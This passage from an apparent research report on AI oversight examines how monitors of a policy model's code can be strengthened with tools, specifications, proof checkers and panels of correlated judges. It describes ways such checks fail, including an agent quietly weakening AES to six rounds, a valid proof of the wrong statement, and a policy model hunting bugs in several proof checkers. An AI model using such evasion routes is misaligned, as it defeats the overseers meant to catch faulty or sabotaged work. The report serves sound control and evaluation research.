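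These models are old, but OpenAI found something similar with its own code reviewer. When the reviewer could search the whole codebase and run code, it caught more faults and was right more often when it flagged something. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to run code as they reason, because judges that only read text struggle with exact calculation.

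The advantage was larger when a program replaced the judge completely. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading 120 attempts by AI agents at tasks in desktop software. A program written to inspect the final state of the application agreed with human graders on 113 attempts, while an AI judge that read the agent's actions and screenshots agreed with them on 95.

This is probably weak evidence about the judge's skill, because the judge mostly lacked information that the program had. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells, which is hard to see in a screenshot but obvious in the file.

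### The specification problem

Every tool that checks a program needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. The specification can be as simple as "don't crash", but writing a more demanding one takes skill in the domain.

Anthropic measured how much the missing specification matters. It gave Claude Mythos 5 code containing 21 known logic bugs, which break a rule that the program should follow but often cause no crash. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports how many the model found with four methods, first from the code alone and then with the broken rule supplied:

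| Method | Code alone | Code and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and finds which values lead down each path through the code. While preparing that test with the rules supplied, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only 2. A monitor that dismissed anything its tool couldn't confirm would have rejected 11 correct findings.

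Some of these bugs may have been in the models' training data. Without seeing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least 8 of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024, and a rule could have helped the model recall them. But recall probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since those models recalled at most one of the 11 newer bugs.

Without the rules, skill mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the 21 bugs by code review and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Anthropic compared the models only without the rules, so it is unclear whether supplying them would close that gap.

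Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes an even larger effect. Five leading models reviewed their own code for ten common problems that appear only in live use. They caught 13% of the problems in an open review and all of them when asked what could break in production. But some of the questions nearly gave away the answer. For the problem that arises when many clients retry a failed request at once, the models were asked what would happen if 1,000 clients did so.

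Writing the specification can be harder than writing the proof. The company Succinct used Claude to formalize results from a cryptography paper. Its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the main bottleneck for the people involved was preparing the definitions and theorem statements, because they had to check every line against the paper and Claude's versions were hard to read. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that AI-written specifications can create a false sense of security.

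A real specification can depend on details that an outsider wouldn't guess. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that any transaction accepted by the company's blockchain can pay its fees. Accounts normally have to keep a reserve, but some may spend from it if they haven't recently sent certain kinds of request. A monitor that didn't know about this exception could easily approve the wrong property.

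For some changes, the old program can supply the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that automatically generates, from existing code, a theorem that any correct translation of that code must satisfy. If the agent was only asked to make the encryption program faster, the new version should produce exactly the same encrypted files as the old one, given the same keys and random values. Comparing the two would expose the missing rounds on the first file, even if the checker didn't know why AES has ten. But this comparison can't help with a new feature, and it would preserve any weakness already in the old program.

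A domain expert can also write a specification once and let a weaker monitor apply it to thousands of changes. The expert still has some work to do after that, because the specification changes as the software does. In *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library with a machine-checked security proof, a change to the shared specification may require updating two separate proofs.

### Choosing a tool and reading the result

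Some work takes too much computation to run, such as the attack on seven-round AES, and some has no ready-made test. *Aletheia* (2026) notes that self-contained programs with test cases are scarce even for programming competitions, and that automatically generated tests often leave parts of the code unchecked. Open-ended tasks are even harder to test because a correct result is difficult to define.

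Even with suitable tools, someone has to pick the right one. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes an effort to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language. The effort uses four verification tools and is considering four more, because no single tool can handle all the code. One suits straightforward functions, while another handles complicated data structures in memory.

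In Findeis and colleagues' system, the AI model decides which tools would help, and the system falls back on the unaided judge if it picks none. A monitor that is weak in a domain may also be bad at that choice. Suppose that, for bad changes in cryptography, it picks a suitable tool 80% of the time, the property it tests covers the fault in 70% of those cases, and it reads the result correctly 95% of the time. Even if the tool itself never makes a mistake, the detection rate is

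$$0.80 \times 0.70 \times 0.95 = 53\%$$

A passed check can also make people careless. Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers reacted positively to 80% of their reviewer's comments, but warn that programmers may come to rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game the checks.

### Proofs supplied by the policy model

A developer could require the policy model to prove its own work correct. The model would only write the proof, and a separate checker would decide whether each step follows. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

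A proof checker can be small because it doesn't have to find the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person could read. Lean's kernel, the part that checks the logic, has roughly 20,000 lines, and van Doorn (2025) puts independent checkers at 6,000 to 8,000. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says he doesn't understand the proof yet, but the computer is "way pickier than I am". A monitor with no skill in number theory could run the same check.

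Small programs can still have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). The proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and developers have fixed both. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, outside the kernel, that made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct.

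Using several checkers helps, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a false proof that the official kernel accepted and some independently built kernels rejected. But the Collatz case is a reason to be careful about relying on several checkers against a skilled adversary. A policy model that is very good at finding software bugs might search for one in each checker, whereas an honest mistake would get past all of them only by chance.

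A more ordinary danger is a valid proof of the wrong statement. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows that Lean will accept "1 + 0 = 0" if an earlier line redefines addition as multiplication. Rute also warns about extra axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, and about contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem, which make any statement provable. A person relying on the proof can skip its steps but has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms.

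A monitor's weak domain can matter again here. The agent that cut AES to six rounds could supply a valid proof that decryption reverses encryption, and a monitor that knew little about cryptography might wrongly conclude that the program was secure.

It is safer for the developer to write the statement in advance and let the policy model supply only the proof. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that when Claude produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in September 2026, a separate program confirmed that the proof's statement matched the one already in Lean's main mathematical library. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Most software has no such statement to compare against, so someone who understands the domain would have to write one.

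## Combining several monitors

For work that no tool can check, a developer can run more than one monitor, but this works only if their weak domains differ. For example, if one is weak in cryptography and another in web security, each might catch what the other misses.

The developer also needs a rule for turning several verdicts into one decision. With a majority vote, the system flags an output when more than half the monitors do. With an any-flag rule, a single flag is enough. With routing, the system sends each output only to the monitor most likely to judge it well.

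### Misses and false alarms under each rule

Suppose three monitors each miss 30% of the bad outputs in a domain. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same output only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But suppose 20 of the 30 points are shared, so that a fifth of the bad outputs fool every monitor, and each monitor misses another 10% independently of the others. The chance that all three miss is then

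$$0.20 + 0.80 \times \left(\frac{0.10}{0.80}\right)^3 = 20.2\%$$

The two extra monitors have cut the misses from 30% to 20%, when the developer might have expected 3%.

The next table adds a case in which one monitor misses 10% of the bad outputs in the domain and the other two each miss 90%. Each monitor has a false alarm rate of 2%. Misses and false alarms are independent across monitors.

| Rule | Missed, independent | Missed, 20 points shared | Missed, one strong and two weak | False alarm rate |
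|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 21.6% | 23.4% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| Any flag | 2.7% | 20.2% | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| Routing to the best monitor | 30% | 30% | 10% | 2% |

Majority voting is a poor way to cover a weak domain, because the two weak monitors outvote the strong one. Its benefit is fewer false alarms. An any-flag rule keeps the strong monitor's catches but nearly triples the false alarm rate, to 5.9% of good outputs. A fair comparison would be with a single monitor at a looser setting that gives the same false alarm rate, since that setting would also catch more bad outputs.

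The false alarms of combined monitors can overlap almost completely or add up to more than expected. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested three scanners that look for malicious code in AI model files. The strongest caught all 70 malicious families and wrongly flagged 60 of 65 harmless ones, and adding the other two scanners changed neither number. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When the defenses ran one at a time, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. When they ran together, they refused 83%, because two of them alter the prompt or its context, which triggered refusals that none had produced alone. A developer therefore has to measure the false alarm rate of the combined system.

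### How often models fail together

The 20 shared points are an assumption. How realistic it is depends on correlated errors, the tendency of different models to fail on the same items, often with the same wrong answer.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

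These percentages don't show how often two models are both wrong, which determines how many bad outputs both would miss. They matter most for a monitor that checks an output against its own answer. When such a monitor gets a four-option question wrong, it would approve 33% of other models' wrong answers by chance, but 60% at the rate on the first leaderboard. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

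Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared failure directly. Their judges had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a test called RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

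$$e_1 e_2 + \rho \sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Two independent judges with 8% error rates would both be wrong 0.6% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would both be wrong 4.8% of the time. In the example with 20 shared points, the correlation between any two monitors' misses is 0.58, which is close to 0.56, so that example is realistic for leading models, at least on this kind of task.

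The same correlation gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading judges were equivalent to 1.4. The equivalent number of independent judges describes how much averaging the votes reduces random error, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

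Voting can still help less than expected. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have scored about 94%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Some of the judges' shared errors may not be real errors, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people and some questions were ambiguous.

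A much weaker model can be a useful partner for a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading judges and those of small open judges, and the small judges were wrong about 34% of the time. By the formula above, a leading judge and a small one would both be wrong about 3.6% of the time, less often than two leading judges. But they would disagree on about 35% of cases instead of 6%, and somebody would have to work out which was right. Adding small judges had mixed effects on majority votes. On RewardBench, the three leading judges scored 93.3% and a mixed group of eleven scored 91.5%. On a set of safety comparisons, the leading judges scored 68.0% and the mixed group scored 71.3%.

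A low average correlation between monitors' votes can hide a weakness that several monitors share, just as an average score can hide a weakness in one. Hossain and colleagues changed some of the reference labels so that a group of judges with the same bias failed together. The majority's decisions became less reliable, yet the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

### Measuring similarity with CAPA

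Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models with 90% accuracy agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the real models agree 91% of the time, CAPA is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

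Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

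A monitor should therefore differ from the policy model as well as from the other monitors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more a model's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted, even when the two models came from different families.

A strong model can also learn from a weaker one that differs from it. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model generally gained more when its supervisor was less similar to it. The weak supervisor answered some questions correctly that the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the weak supervisor's labels instead, the strong model got 42% of these questions right. This suggests that the weak model had some knowledge the strong one lacked, and a developer wants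 the same from a second monitor.

Such differences seem to be shrinking among the best models. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose. Buying a monitor from another company doesn't reliably avoid this problem. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their texts. The pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much correlated failure, beyond chance, as the pairs with the most. The link was modest once they accounted for capability and meaning, so the comparison could help a developer choose candidates but can't replace testing them.

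### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, provide a good example of a narrow domain. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each:

| Method | Questions right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 15 models | 257 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 276 | 90.5% |
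| At least one model right | 300 | 98.4% |

The vote did worse than the best model because the models made the same mistakes. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for a developer who knows which model is best. But the average model scored only about 75%, so a developer who had to pick one at random would do about 10 points better with the vote.

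The 98.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because models probably got some of the 24 extra questions right by luck. If the other 14 models had guessed independently on the questions Gemini got wrong, at least one would have been right 98% of the time. Real models' answers overlap, so guessing would achieve less than that. On 22 of the 300 questions, no more than three models were right, fewer than the average of 3.75 if all 15 models had guessed at random.

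### What a router would need to know

To recover those 24 questions, a router would have to predict which model to trust on each one. Knowing a question's area of law would help little, because the models ranked in much the same order in every area.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate what some model knows from what a router can use. If *Z* is everything the router sees before it chooses, the best accuracy any router can reach is

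$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_m P(\text{model } m \text{ is right} \mid Z)\right]$$

Suppose one model is right on half the questions and another is right on the other half. For every question, one of the two models is right, but if nothing in a question shows which half it belongs to, even the best possible router is right only 50% of the time.

Routers usually recover only a little of the possible gain. With eight small models on four benchmarks, Shihab and colleagues found that the gap between the best single model and always choosing a correct model where one exists was 9.7 to 30.7 points, and that the best router closed 7.5% to 14.4% of it. At that rate, a router would gain two or three of the 24 law questions. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best remained 10.6 to 29.4 points short of that ideal. The routers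 had mostly learned which models are strong overall. Ten times as much training data, larger models for reading the questions and more fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points on average.

Luck explains part of the unrecovered gap, but how much varies. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) found that sampling noise could reproduce 0.096 of an apparent 0.113 gap between five training runs of one model. But when Lu and colleagues sampled each answer ten times on one of their benchmarks, about 93% of the gap remained. In that case, other models could answer the questions without relying on luck, but the routers failed to identify those models.

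Routing works much better when the task type is obvious and the best model depends on it. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions from seven task types, including coding, arithmetic and tool use. On 29 questions, the best single model was wrong and another was right. A fixed table that assigned one model to each task type recovered 21 of them. That figure is probably too high, because Lee built and scored the table on the same questions. Still, a simple table would plausibly help more with these tasks, because coding and arithmetic differ far more than tax law and labor law do.

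A monitor's own confidence is a less reliable signal for choosing which cases to send to a stronger monitor. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), sending a small judge's uncertain cases to a stronger judge beat sending random cases by 1.5 to 5 points. On one test, though, the system had to send 80% of cases to come within a point of the stronger judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that choosing the cases where a judge's margin was narrowest worked about as well as choosing at random.

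### Choosing which monitor to add

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, offer a practical way to decide. They start with a small set of labeled cases and ask how much each candidate judge improves predictions once the existing judges' verdicts are known. A candidate that adds nothing is a copy, and they drop it. One that helps across the whole set joins the permanent panel. One that helps only on a particular kind of case is a specialist, and they call it only for those cases. They tested the result on cases they had held back:

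| Task | Best single judge | All judges vote | Selected judges | Average number of judges called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers, some deliberately misleading | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Code that may pass only its public tests | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.7 |
| Jailbreak safety | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| Comparing ordinary chatbot answers | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

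Specialists helped most in the first row, where the dataset's labels identified the type of case in advance. A developer routing real work needs a similar signal that doesn't depend on knowing the answer. This can be easy for code, because a program can detect when a change touches an encryption library.

Routing mistakes reduce the number of bad changes caught, though. If a specialised detector catches 90% of bad cryptographic changes, the general monitor catches 10%, and the router sends 80% of such changes to the detector and the rest to the general monitor, the system catches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. Running the detector on everything would avoid those mistakes but add its false alarms on ordinary code.

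To choose between candidates, the developer should look at the bad outputs that the existing monitor misses. Suppose it misses 30 out of 100 in cryptography, and the developer sets each candidate to add the same number of false alarms (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Caught alone | Caught among the 30 misses | Caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same monitor, run again | 70 | 3 | 73 |
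| Another general monitor | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Specialised detector | 60 | 24 | 94 |

The specialised detector has the lowest detection rate by itself but is easily the best addition. Running the same monitor again is a useful baseline, because a candidate that helps no more than a rerun adds only another try.

Another general monitor is worth adding when the existing one misses things across many subjects, or when nobody knows where it is weak. The new monitor should differ from both the existing monitor and the policy model, and the developer must be able to handle its false alarms. A specialised detector helps more when the weak domain is known, other general monitors are also weak there, and a program can recognize work in that domain.

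Thirty misses are enough to reveal a difference as large as 9 versus 24. But if the existing monitor missed only 5% of bad outputs, the developer would need about 600 labeled bad cases to find 30 misses.
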